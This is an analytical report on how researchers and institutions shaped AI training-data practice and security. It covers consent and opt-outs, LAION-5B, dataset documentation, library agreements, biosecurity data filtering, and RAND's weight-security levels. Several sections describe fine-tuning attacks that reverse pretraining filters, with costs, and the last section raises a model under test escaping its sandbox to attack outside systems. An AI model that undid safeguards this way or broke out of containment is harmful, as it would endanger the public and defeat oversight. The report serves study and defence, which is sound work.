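
Only dozens of people and organisations, out of a vast number of programmers, had asked BigCode to remove their code by the time it trained its models. Most programmers had probably never heard of The Stack, BigCode's dataset, so the small number of requests is weak evidence that few of them mind. The opt-out also covered only repositories under a person's own account, so copies in other people's repositories could remain.

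Apertus relied on opt-outs that website owners had already made. Many owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, which pages not to collect, although a crawler can ignore it. The Swiss team checked which sites were refusing AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed their pages from older collections too. A newspaper that first objected in 2024 could therefore have its 2015 articles excluded. The team gave up data and some specialised knowledge, so Apertus comes closer to the fourth grade than most of these cases. But a publicly funded team had less to lose than a company about to be overtaken by a rival.

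Critics reply that none of this is consent. A nurse who described a difficult shift on a public forum in 2012 couldn't have agreed to let her post be used to train a language model, because there was no such use to agree to then. She may not know that a developer has it. If she finds out, she can't edit the forum's robots.txt file, because it belongs to the site's owner.

Website owners' behaviour suggests that the critics are right not to treat silence as agreement. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study by a volunteer research group called the Data Provenance Initiative, led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined 14,000 web domains behind three large training datasets and found that restrictions had risen rapidly within a year. By spring 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of all the text in Google's C4 dataset and more than 28% of the text from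 its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of the text in C4. Many owners evidently objected once they understood what was happening, though others may have wanted to sell their content, and their own writers may have felt differently.

Defenders of opt-outs argue that a developer can't write to the author of every page on the web. European law also allows companies to mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, so a developer that honours a refusal in Europe may be doing no more than the law requires. Open licences have a similar weakness. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that someone who chose an open licence may not have thought about language models, though most such licences allow reuse in media not yet invented.

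The critics have the stronger argument about the word, because a developer can't conclude that people who didn't opt out agreed. An opt-out is still worth having if people know about it and can use it before training begins. The case for asking first is strongest where the owner is easy to find, as *Le Monde* was, and weakest for a page that somebody posted anonymously 15 years ago.

### LAION-5B and illegal images

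There are reasons besides copyright and consent to examine what is in a dataset. In March 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion captions, each paired with a link to an image on the web. LAION used software to remove pairs whose caption did not appear to match the image, and it labelled images that seemed sexual or otherwise unsafe so that users could filter them out. Stability AI and its partners used parts of the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

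In October 2021, Abeba Birhane and two colleagues warned that an earlier LAION dataset of 400 million image-text pairs contained pornographic and racist material. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Researchers can't lawfully browse for such images, so he compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with databases that child protection organisations maintain. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

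LAION withdrew both datasets as the report came out. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, which has about 5.5 billion pairs. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. It offered a second version that also left out most other sexual material. People with an old copy could compare it with the new release to find what to delete.

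Specialist organisations supplied the lists, so LAION's correction is evidence of the third grade. However, a public scandal prompted it, and a recommendation alone might not have. Some developers had already trained models on images from the original links, and LAION could not make anyone delete old copies of the dataset. Thiel could find the problem only because LAION had published its links, and outsiders can't run the same check on a company's private collection of images. His method also would not work for every kind of harmful material, since nobody keeps a list of fingerprints for text that teaches dangerous skills.

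### Keeping records

Better records would have made many of these disputes easier to settle. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The dataset's builders would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should and shouldn't use it for, how they distribute it, and who will maintain it.

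The idea caught on unevenly. Hugging Face adopted a similar form, called a dataset card. Xinyu Yang and colleagues (2024) examined all 7,433 cards on the site and found that 86% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had text in every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Researchers wrote much more about their data than about its risks and limitations, a section that received only about 2% of the words.

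Dataset records can also be wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative's first audit, in 2023, covered more than 1,800 text datasets used to teach models particular tasks. On popular hosting sites, over 70% of the datasets had no licence listed, and over half of the listed licences were wrong, often more permissive than the original. The auditors cut the share with no known licence to about 30% by tracing datasets to their creators. They put the results into a searchable catalogue, from which Kandpal and colleagues later chose material for the Common Pile.

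Another audit, published in December 2024, covered nearly 4,000 datasets of text, speech and video. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences themselves, but more than 80% of the content came from sources that restricted commercial use. A developer who checked only a dataset's own licence would usually have missed the restrictions on its sources.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, released Croissant in March 2024 to make dataset documentation readable by software. A Croissant file gives a dataset's name, licence and creators in a fixed format, lists the dataset's files, and describes how they fit together. Programs can use this information to load the data or to search for datasets with a particular licence. A related vocabulary covers details such as how the builders collected and labelled the data.

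Hugging Face and Kaggle, another site that hosts datasets, generate Croissant files automatically, so hundreds of thousands of datasets now have one. In 2025 NeurIPS began to require a Croissant file for new datasets submitted to its datasets and benchmarks track. Reviewers can see whether the file exists, which puts the format at the third grade, but complying takes almost no effort. The requirement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If an uploader gives the wrong licence for a dataset, the software will copy the mistake into the Croissant file and help it spread.

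### What the 30 practitioners recommended

On 11 June 2024, Mozilla and EleutherAI brought together 30 researchers and practitioners to agree on how to build open datasets. Baack and colleagues published the resulting paper in January 2025. They distinguish between datasets that others can reproduce, datasets that anyone can download, and datasets whose contents are all openly licensed. They class the original Pile as downloadable but not openly licensed.

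Their seven principles include fostering competition, making datasets reproducible, reducing harm, improving the range of languages and cultures, and preserving data for the long term. The practical advice is more informative. Builders should:

- record the web address, date and licence of each item in a form that software can read;
- explain what they mean by "high-quality" data and publish the code they used to filter it;
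- let people check whether their work is in a dataset, and provide a way to remove it;
- give something back, as the Common Pile team did by sending transcripts to the owners of the YouTube channels it used;
- avoid adding new restrictions to works in the public domain;
- write terms of use only if they have a way to enforce them.

Some of this advice conflicts. If people can withdraw their data at any time, researchers who use the dataset a year apart will have different versions and may not be able to repeat one another's experiments. Baack and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest documenting removals carefully, which helps but doesn't resolve it. They also ask governments for a safe harbour, a period in which a builder could correct a licensing mistake without facing an immediate lawsuit.

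Public institutions could make the work much easier. Baack and colleagues cite a New York Public Library estimate that about 480,000 American books from 1929 to 1989 are in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyrights. No one has identified which books they are. Google has scanned many old books in partnership with libraries, but outsiders can't download them freely in bulk.

The recommendations are evidence of the second grade, a norm adopted in writing. The Common Pile follows many of them, but this is not evidence that they worked, because its builders brought an early draft to the meeting and the participants used it as a case study. The guidance was largely a record of what careful builders were already doing.

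### The research libraries' statement

Baack and colleagues also asked how to persuade libraries and museums to share data openly rather than sign exclusive agreements with large technology companies. The question soon became more urgent as developers ran short of new text on the web and began asking libraries for unpublished letters, oral histories and other material that may exist in only one place. Companies usually offer to pay for digitisation and ask for training data in return, according to Library Journal's *Archiving with AI*. OpenAI funded a pilot project of this kind at Oxford's Bodleian Libraries in 2025.

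Leo Lo, who became head of the University of Virginia (UVA) Library that year, thought that libraries should not have to answer such offers one at a time. His library first wrote a protocol for its own use, which he presented in January 2026 under the slogan "No access without control," according to UVA Library's *Protecting what remains*. After a session at the Association of Research Libraries with people from more than 42 institutions, a smaller group turned its ideas into a shared text, according to the library's *Joining Forces*.

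The worry is that training can't be undone. Lo (2026) argues in *Memory Without Origin* that a library permanently loses its say over how others use a collection unless it has secured protections by contract beforehand. For example, some of Virginia's material came from Indigenous communities. If one of them later asks the library to stop showing a recording, the library can take it off its website but can't remove it from a model already trained on it.

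The *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026) took effect on 3 April 2026 for 12 months. Signatories promise to:

1. classify each request as retrieval, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), general training or evaluation, and make the company say which it wants;
2. treat money for digitisation and rights to train as separate agreements;
3. find out whether the system's answers will be traceable to the original documents, and whether the library can have its material removed;
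4. prefer retrieval, in which the system looks up documents that the library still controls;
5. start from a presumption against broad commercial training where tracing and control are unrealistic;
6. contribute to a confidential ledger of the kinds of request they receive and the general terms on offer.

The 12 founding signatories were the libraries of Virginia, Duke, Florida, Florida State, Northwestern, Oklahoma State, Rice, Rochester, Tulane, Wisconsin–Madison, Wayne State and Washington University in St. Louis. WashU Libraries' *Statement of Shared Practice on AI Training Models and Archival Collections* gives the number as 11, presumably because it leaves out Virginia as the coordinator. By November 2026 more than 20 institutions had joined, including the National University of Singapore, according to Lo's interview in 赵 (2026), *“AI答案经济”来临，图书馆如何守住知识的可信度？*.

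The promises are easy to keep, because signatories don't have to refuse any request, can withdraw at any time by written notice, and face no penalty for falling short. Signing takes about 60 seconds, according to UVA Library's *Frequently asked questions about the AI Statement of Shared Practice*, although the head of the institution must sign. The statement doesn't cover ordinary published books, existing contracts or older digitisation partnerships. The ledger excludes prices, and each library decides what to enter. This probably protects the signatories from a charge of fixing prices or organising a boycott, but it also means that a library can't use the ledger to judge whether a company's offer is good.

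Some signatories seem to have understood the text they signed as stricter than it is. *Tulane Libraries joins coalition setting standards for AI access to archival material* (Cowen, 2026) reports that Tulane's dean of libraries announced the decision with the words "No access without control". That is the slogan of Virginia's own protocol, which Tulane had not signed.

The evidence so far is again of the second grade. Lo said in the same interview that Virginia basically turns down training deals until companies can show that they will trace sources and stop on request. These refusals would be a sign of compliance if others could check them, but Virginia wrote its stricter protocol before the shared text and would presumably have refused anyway. A library changing a contract because of the shared text would be better evidence. The ledger might contain such a case, but it is confidential.

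The strongest criticism concerned Virginia's protocol and came before the text took effect. Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance, a non-profit that supports access to knowledge, argues in the organisation's *Library and Archives 101* (2026) that libraries should not decide who may read a document based on what the reader will do with it. He accepts that some material needs protection, such as records that could endanger living people, but thinks libraries should restrict those particular records and not a whole kind of technology. He adds that companies with lawyers will negotiate access while small research groups give up, and that a library hoping to be paid has a reason to keep its collection closed.

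Hansen also says that one of the protocol's conditions is impossible to meet. It requires a link between a model's answer and a particular letter before training can begin, which in effect bans training. A retrieval system can cite the letter it has just looked up, but a trained model has no record of such a link, and researchers can only estimate how much each document influenced an answer.

UVA Library replies that the shared text concerns archives, which hold papers on terms agreed with donors who could not have foreseen AI training. This answer works well for a family's letters but less well for material that came with no conditions. Hansen's point about impossibility also applies only partly, because signatories are asked to find out whether tracing is possible but are not obliged to refuse if it isn't. Thomas Padilla, a librarian at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, found Hansen more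 persuasive but would still let communities keep material such as Indigenous data and oral histories out of training.

The discussion that Padilla (2026) began in *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests* also revealed a problem that no such statement can solve: a developer that asks permission can end up with less material than one that doesn't. Hansen had written that the Dutch national library restricted commercial AI companies while giving the same material to GPT-NL, a government-backed language model. Steven Claeyssens, a curator there, corrected him, explaining that the library offered both only works in the public domain because its agreements with publishers did not allow AI training on the rest. GPT-NL's developers had asked what they could use and kept to the answer, but the library had indications that large companies had collected some of the copyrighted pages without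 asking.

The libraries' promises cover requests for access, but a company can send a crawler without making a request. ARL Policy Notes' *Research Library Collections and AI* (2026) describes libraries struggling with heavy crawler traffic while also receiving offers of partnership. A technical defence at the University of North Carolina cut malicious traffic by 81% in a week, a more measurable effect than the shared text has produced so far. Crawlers can't reach undigitised material, so a library can still withhold it, though the company can try another library. Oxford was not among the founding signatories, and the introduction to Lo's interview reports that it has allowed OpenAI to train on historical texts from the Bodleian.

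### From voluntary records to the EU's template

In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for the training-data summary that the AI Act requires from makers of general-purpose models. Companies must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for a given type of content. They must also say whether they used licensed data, user data or text generated by other models. For data collected from the web, they have to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A final part covers how the company respected opt-outs and removed illegal material.

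Much of this resembles a datasheet, and there is also a more direct connection through the people involved. In June 2024 Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla, Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future and their colleague Zuzanna Warso published a proposed template for these summaries. Like the final version, it organised the summary around where data came from and what the developer did to it. Gahntz and Keller also contributed to the paper by Baack and colleagues.

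That resemblance does not prove influence, because both templates started from the text of the AI Act, which legislators had already approved. Under that text, a summary should list the main datasets and explain the other sources. Without a record of how the Commission reached its decisions, it is safer to credit dataset researchers with showing that such documentation was practical than with writing the rule.

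The Commission also left out much of what the researchers recommended. A company doesn't have to give the licence of each document, release its filters or let people search for their own work. A novelist whose short stories appeared on a small website probably won't find that site in the top 10% of domains, and so won't learn whether a developer used the stories. But the duty is enforceable, unlike voluntary documentation. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Meta could decline to sign the Code of Practice, but it has to publish this summary for the models it offers in Europe.

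## How have researchers shaped the removal of dangerous material from training data?

Open licences and opt-outs protect the people who made the data, but curation can also be meant to protect the public from the finished model, by leaving out material that could help someone make a biological weapon. This is harder than removing links to illegal images, as LAION did, because most of this knowledge, which specialists call dual-use, is lawful, published and useful to people who develop vaccines.

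Researchers have promoted two ways to keep dangerous material out of a model. A developer can filter it out before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a broad body of data. Or whoever holds the data can restrict who gets it, so that a careless or malicious developer can't train on it. Much of the case for restricting access comes from experiments with filtering.

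### The 2025 Asilomar statement

In February 2025 scientists held a summit in Monterey, California, to mark 50 years since the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. The 1975 organisers had held a vote on a single text by show of hands. This time participants spent three months drafting and endorsing separate statements, called entreaties. Each needed endorsement from at least 10% of attendees, and 27 got it, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* gives the threshold as 30 people.

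More than 100 researchers endorsed a statement on preventing the use of AI for "deliberately harmful applications such as bioweapons development". One of its suggestions is tiered access to data, though the drafters warned that tiers alone would not be enough. Yana Bromberg, one of the statement's leaders, acknowledges in *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology* that many of the safeguards researchers have proposed have yet to be developed or properly evaluated.

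Some later accounts, including Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), say the 100 signatories endorsed a detailed framework for classifying biological data, which appeared in *Science* a year after the summit. They had endorsed only the earlier statement. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) present the framework as their own expansion of the statement's call for access controls, and four of the 12 authors had signed the statement. The difference matters because someone can agree that some data needs protection but reject a particular list of which data to protect.

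A third text, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), is also easy to confuse with these. It drew on discussions among more than 100 experts at another Asilomar conference, in April 2026, but the conference secretariat adopted the principles itself.

### Five levels for biological data

The framework in *Science* sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name imitates the biosafety levels that laboratories use, but the two scales don't correspond. A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could learn from it, not on how dangerous the organism is to handle. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper by an overlapping team, set out the levels and possible controls, in outline as follows:

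| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) | No restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Also verified identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Also approval of each use, within a secure system |
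| 4 | Changes that could make such viruses more dangerous than known ones | Also screening in advance |

The secure systems for the top two levels are called trusted research environments. An approved scientist sends code to the data, the code runs there, and only results that pass a check can leave. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through a platform called OpenSAFELY. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works for training large AI models, which needs far more computing power.

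Bloomfield and Berke's team wants the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would review each classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board itself would handle the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal rulings to an independent body.

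These details respond to complaints about the NIH, whose committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data and give scientists little chance of appeal. Unlike the recombinant DNA guidelines, the proposed rules would also bind companies that take no NIH money. If Congress is slow, the team would let the NIH issue a first version, much as it did in the 1970s.

Most data would stay open because open access has generally served science well. The restrictions would apply only to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already on the internet. The team sees new data as a good place to apply controls because producing it takes expertise and money, while AI tools are getting easier to obtain.

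The team acknowledges that its placement of data in each level is partly guesswork. It assumes that a model learns more of concern from measurements of how a virus behaves than from genetic sequences alone. But some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and if that continues, the levels would need revising. Five of the companion paper's nine authors had support, directly or through their employer, from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks. The authors say the foundation had no role in the research, but a sceptic could suspect that it funds people who already share its concerns.

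### Evo 2 and ESM3

Some developers of biological models had begun leaving data out before the summit. In 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, a model that generates proteins. The company trained the open-weight version without a large set of viral proteins. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, developed Evo 2, a model that works with DNA, with Nvidia and researchers at Stanford, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco. In February 2025, the month of the summit, the team announced that they had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data, Euronews reported.

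Both models were worse at tasks involving viruses. Outsiders can check this by running the models, so the exclusions count as third-grade evidence. But the summit's statement can't have caused the exclusions. Participants discussed Evo 2 as an example while working out what to recommend.

Biosecurity researchers may still have influenced Evo 2 from within the project. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and Tina Hernandez-Boussard of Stanford co-wrote the Evo 2 paper as well as both papers on the data levels. This suggests that the people recommending the norm overlapped with those following it, though it doesn't show who decided on the exclusion.

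According to Rice University, a user added the missing data back and posted the altered model online within a month of Evo 2's publication. Some of the researchers behind the data levels later retrained Evo 2 on excluded sequences and found that it got better at predicting related ones. There was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody could tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

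*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers came from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for words on a list, which a language model drew up from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these words and go straight into the training set. A small AI model reads the rest and estimates whether each one is hazardous or ordinary biology. This second stage used only 0.83% as much computation as the training itself, because so few documents reached it.

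For the first 500 billion training tokens of its two main filtered models, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list had flagged, about one in 12. For the last 50 billion tokens, it applied the same rule to one model and used both stages for the other.

The researchers measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice test of harmless biology that stands in for more dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models scored well below the unfiltered one. When the researchers rated each answer separately, without showing the models the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of general ability on tests of unrelated knowledge, reading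 and common sense.

The team also attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous subject, as someone who had downloaded them could. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, and earlier researchers had undone these within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The test ended there, after two passes through the documents, so it did not find the point at which the filtered models' resistance would fail. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text instead quickly broke the older safeguards but taught the filtered models nothing new about the hazardous subject.

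The main limit is that a filtered model can still use information that someone supplies. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. An older safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

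O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper for the model could also read it without the model. This is a fair reply when the paper is easy to understand, but it is less reassuring if the model can explain something the reader couldn't follow alone. A company that keeps its weights secret could even benefit from this limit by training a filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material.

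The team also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training data, which worked no better than filtering and often raised scores on the test. Filtering seems to suit precise facts rather than general behaviour, since other researchers who filtered out toxic text did not reliably get safer models. The experiment is small by commercial standards, and the multiple-choice questions can't measure whether a model would help someone in a laboratory. Outsiders can check much of the work because the team released its code and models, though it withheld the documents it filtered out. The cloud computing company CoreWeave donated computing power to EleutherAI for developing the filters.

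### Does filtering work for protein models?

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about what filtering removes but a less hopeful one about how long the effect lasts. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

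Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting other proteins. The gap grew with model size. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, going from the smallest filtered model to the largest brought 99% of the usual improvement for non-viral proteins but only about 36% for viral ones. However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss in the largest model, and the filter made almost no difference to these predictions for some other families.

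Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the proteins that had been filtered out. Even the largest model recovered almost completely, for less than $80 of computing. They conclude that filtering "does not by itself constitute a robust safeguard". They trained each model only once, used a single family of models, and measured skill at prediction rather than the ability to do harm.

The two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest, because they judged filtering by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with older safeguards and found it far stronger, though they conceded that 10,000 training steps is not very much in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues considered what an attacker could afford, and estimate that one run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack would cost about $50 and reversing that filter less than $100, if the attacker already had suitable text.

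That condition is the strongest remaining argument for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues used test questions and documents that had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. By contrast, most relevant protein data is already public. The protein models learned little about a viral family unless the training set included that family's data, which is encouraging for people who want to control new data. But on one task, fine-tuning on permitted data alone recovered part of the lost skill.

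Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, who co-authored the protein study, had also co-written the companion paper on the data levels. Evidence that filters are weak but access to data matters strengthens the case for their proposal, so a replication by people without a stake in it would be useful. Staff from the UK AI Security Institute also worked on both experiments.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) have since tried to make the effect of filtering last longer. While training a model on filtered text, they periodically adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting the unwanted material. A model with one billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. They tested the method on ordinary medical knowledge, so it is not yet known whether it works as well on the subjects that worry biosecurity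 researchers.

### What commercial developers report

Before *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from all four, including Google's technical report on Gemma 3 and Anthropic's system card (a safety document published with a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. None of these documents gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

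"Harmful content" can also mean many things besides biology. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering widely used in production models, but one of their three examples is Dolma, a public research dataset. Another is Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3, which describes removing personal information, adult sites and other sites that Meta considered harmful. OpenAI was more specific about gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Their model card reports filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters already applied to GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

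Companies therefore can't have taken the idea from *Deep Ignorance*, and O'Brien and colleagues describe the companies' work as concurrent with theirs. Anthropic researchers published their own study of filtering that same August and also found that it weakened a model mainly on the targeted subject.

The companies did have ties to outside researchers. Anjali Gopal of Anthropic co-wrote that study and had also helped create the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues used. She later signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The statement calls for technical guardrails in general and does not mention training data. People who move between these groups can bring an idea into a company without anyone citing a paper, so a missing citation is only weak evidence that outside researchers had no influence.

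For the commercial language models, this is evidence only of written adoption, the second grade. Outsiders can test what a model knows, but a low score could result from later safety training rather than data filtering, and a high score could mean the filter was narrow or failed. ESM3, also a commercial model, is better documented because EvolutionaryScale described the exclusion and measured its effect.

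Developers can test the finished model as well as, or instead of, filtering its training data. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the model had about as much hazardous knowledge as is typical of frontier models. Amazon's threshold for concern is reached when a model gives a non-expert substantial help beyond what public sources offer. The Swiss team behind Apertus took great care over opt-outs from training data but left biological weapons out of its safety tests for the model's next version. It reasoned in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that making these weapons requires specialised equipment and that such tests matter more for frontier models.

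### Loss of useful science

A filtered model may score well on unrelated subjects but lack the skills a vaccine researcher wants. Supporters of the data levels would give such researchers supervised access to the data. Other researchers have tried confining the sensitive knowledge to a small part of a model's weights during training. The developer can then delete that part before a public release and keep a complete version for trusted users.

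However, supervised access takes time that scientists may not have in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, considers how the levels would have worked in January 2020. Scientists shared the virus's genome on 10 January, and companies were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Under the *Science* article's proposal, an expert panel could lift restrictions during an outbreak, but the panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious COVID-19 was. Lifting restrictions automatically would be faster, but it would open the data when a new virus was least understood.

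*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) notes that university promotion committees have only recently begun to reward scientists for releasing code and models openly, and that most would give little credit for a restricted release. Running a controlled service also costs money long after the paper is published. Bloomfield and Berke's team propose public funding for the secure systems, which would help with the expense but would not change how committees treat restricted releases.

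### No agreed list of what is dangerous

Pannu told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks, so some make their best guess and leave out viral data. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by using an existing test to define their target. A company can't do that as easily because its customers include students and doctors who ask ordinary questions about infectious disease.

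The data levels are an attempt at such a list, but biosecurity experts still disagree about what it should cover. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative considers it an open question whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader range of biology.

In the protein study's second-largest model, removing 42 times as many entries increased the damage to viral predictions by only about 1.6 times, so a narrow filter achieved much of what a broad one did. But the effect was mostly limited to the families that the researchers had removed. If a list leaves out a family that later proves dangerous, the filter will probably do little about it. This is a good reason to revise lists regularly, as both papers on the data levels recommend.

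### Data that is already public

Critics can fairly say that restricting data is pointless once anyone can download it. The user who altered Evo 2 didn't need unauthorized access to a laboratory, and the $80 retraining of the protein model used public sequences.

Supporters answer that future data matters more. The US National Academies found in *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) that well-curated biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. Maiwald and colleagues used protein sequences, so retraining may be harder in fields where good data doesn't yet exist. This makes the case for controlling new data stronger than the case for relying on filters alone.

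Access controls might even lead to more sharing. In a memo about US federal data, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) argues that managed access "makes opening data safe". An agency that would otherwise keep a sensitive collection to itself could let approved scientists use it. Whether sharing increases depends on how agencies use the controls, since a cautious official could also apply them to data that is open today.

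### Developers who ignore the norm

A filter affects only the model whose developer uses it. Euronews reported in February 2026 that no universal framework governed these datasets. A developer who wants the best possible virus model has a reason to keep the data that others leave out. Access controls would restrict such developers if they needed new data from a laboratory that followed the rules. But a laboratory in another country could publish similar data openly, and Bloomfield and Berke's team accept that their plan can work in the long run only if all countries with significant biological research adopt similar rules.

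Another option is to control access to the models. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes checking users more carefully for riskier tools. A developer could run a risky model on its own computers and let approved people query it, which would stop them from retraining the weights. Managed access also depends on the developer's cooperation, and it can't restrict models that people have already downloaded.

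Filtering may help even if only some developers do it, provided they make the most capable open-weight models. A person looking for dangerous knowledge would then have to use a weaker model or retrain a stronger one. Retraining is a serious obstacle for someone without the data or the skill, but a minor one for a biologist who has both.

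## How have research institutes shaped the security of AI models?

Research institutes have written advice on two security problems, though they rarely get to see how a company has set up its defences. A developer that lets approved people query a risky biological model on its own computers has to stop everyone else from copying the model. It also has to stop the model from reaching other people's computers during tests.

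### Theft and escape

A frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief can then remove the model's safeguards and use it unmonitored. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, and the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed a leak the following January.

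RAND's researchers concentrated on weights partly because weights are easier to guard than a model's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's basic design, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a company is more likely to notice when someone copies them.

Containment, the isolation of a model under test, is meant to protect outsiders from the model. To find out how well a model can hack, developers give it software tools and a target inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that should have no route to outside systems. If there is a route, the model may attack a real organisation that never agreed to take part. RAND's report covers only theft, so a company could follow all its advice on weights and still run a sandbox that the model can get out of.

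### RAND's five security levels

RAND's security levels describe the strongest attackers a company could probably keep away from its model weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
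| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack opportunistically | Weights kept only on servers, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
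| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when in production use, eight independent layers |

The researchers sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins, and looked for real cases of each. With help from experts, they scored how feasible each method was for each category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level at which the method it countered scored above 1 for the attackers concerned. For example, if a method scored 1 for everyone up to criminal syndicates but 3 for intelligence agencies, the defence belonged in SL4. Eight of the 38 methods were likely to be feasible only for attackers in the top two categories, so a company that worried only about criminals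 could easily overlook them.

The scores are rough summaries of expert opinion, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of figures, and most commented on only a minority of the methods. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

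RAND interviewed 32 experts, although the report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen of the 32 worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and four more were independent experts who had previously worked at such organisations. The others included six government security specialists. The company staff had a stake in which security measures RAND called necessary, especially measures that would slow down their colleagues.

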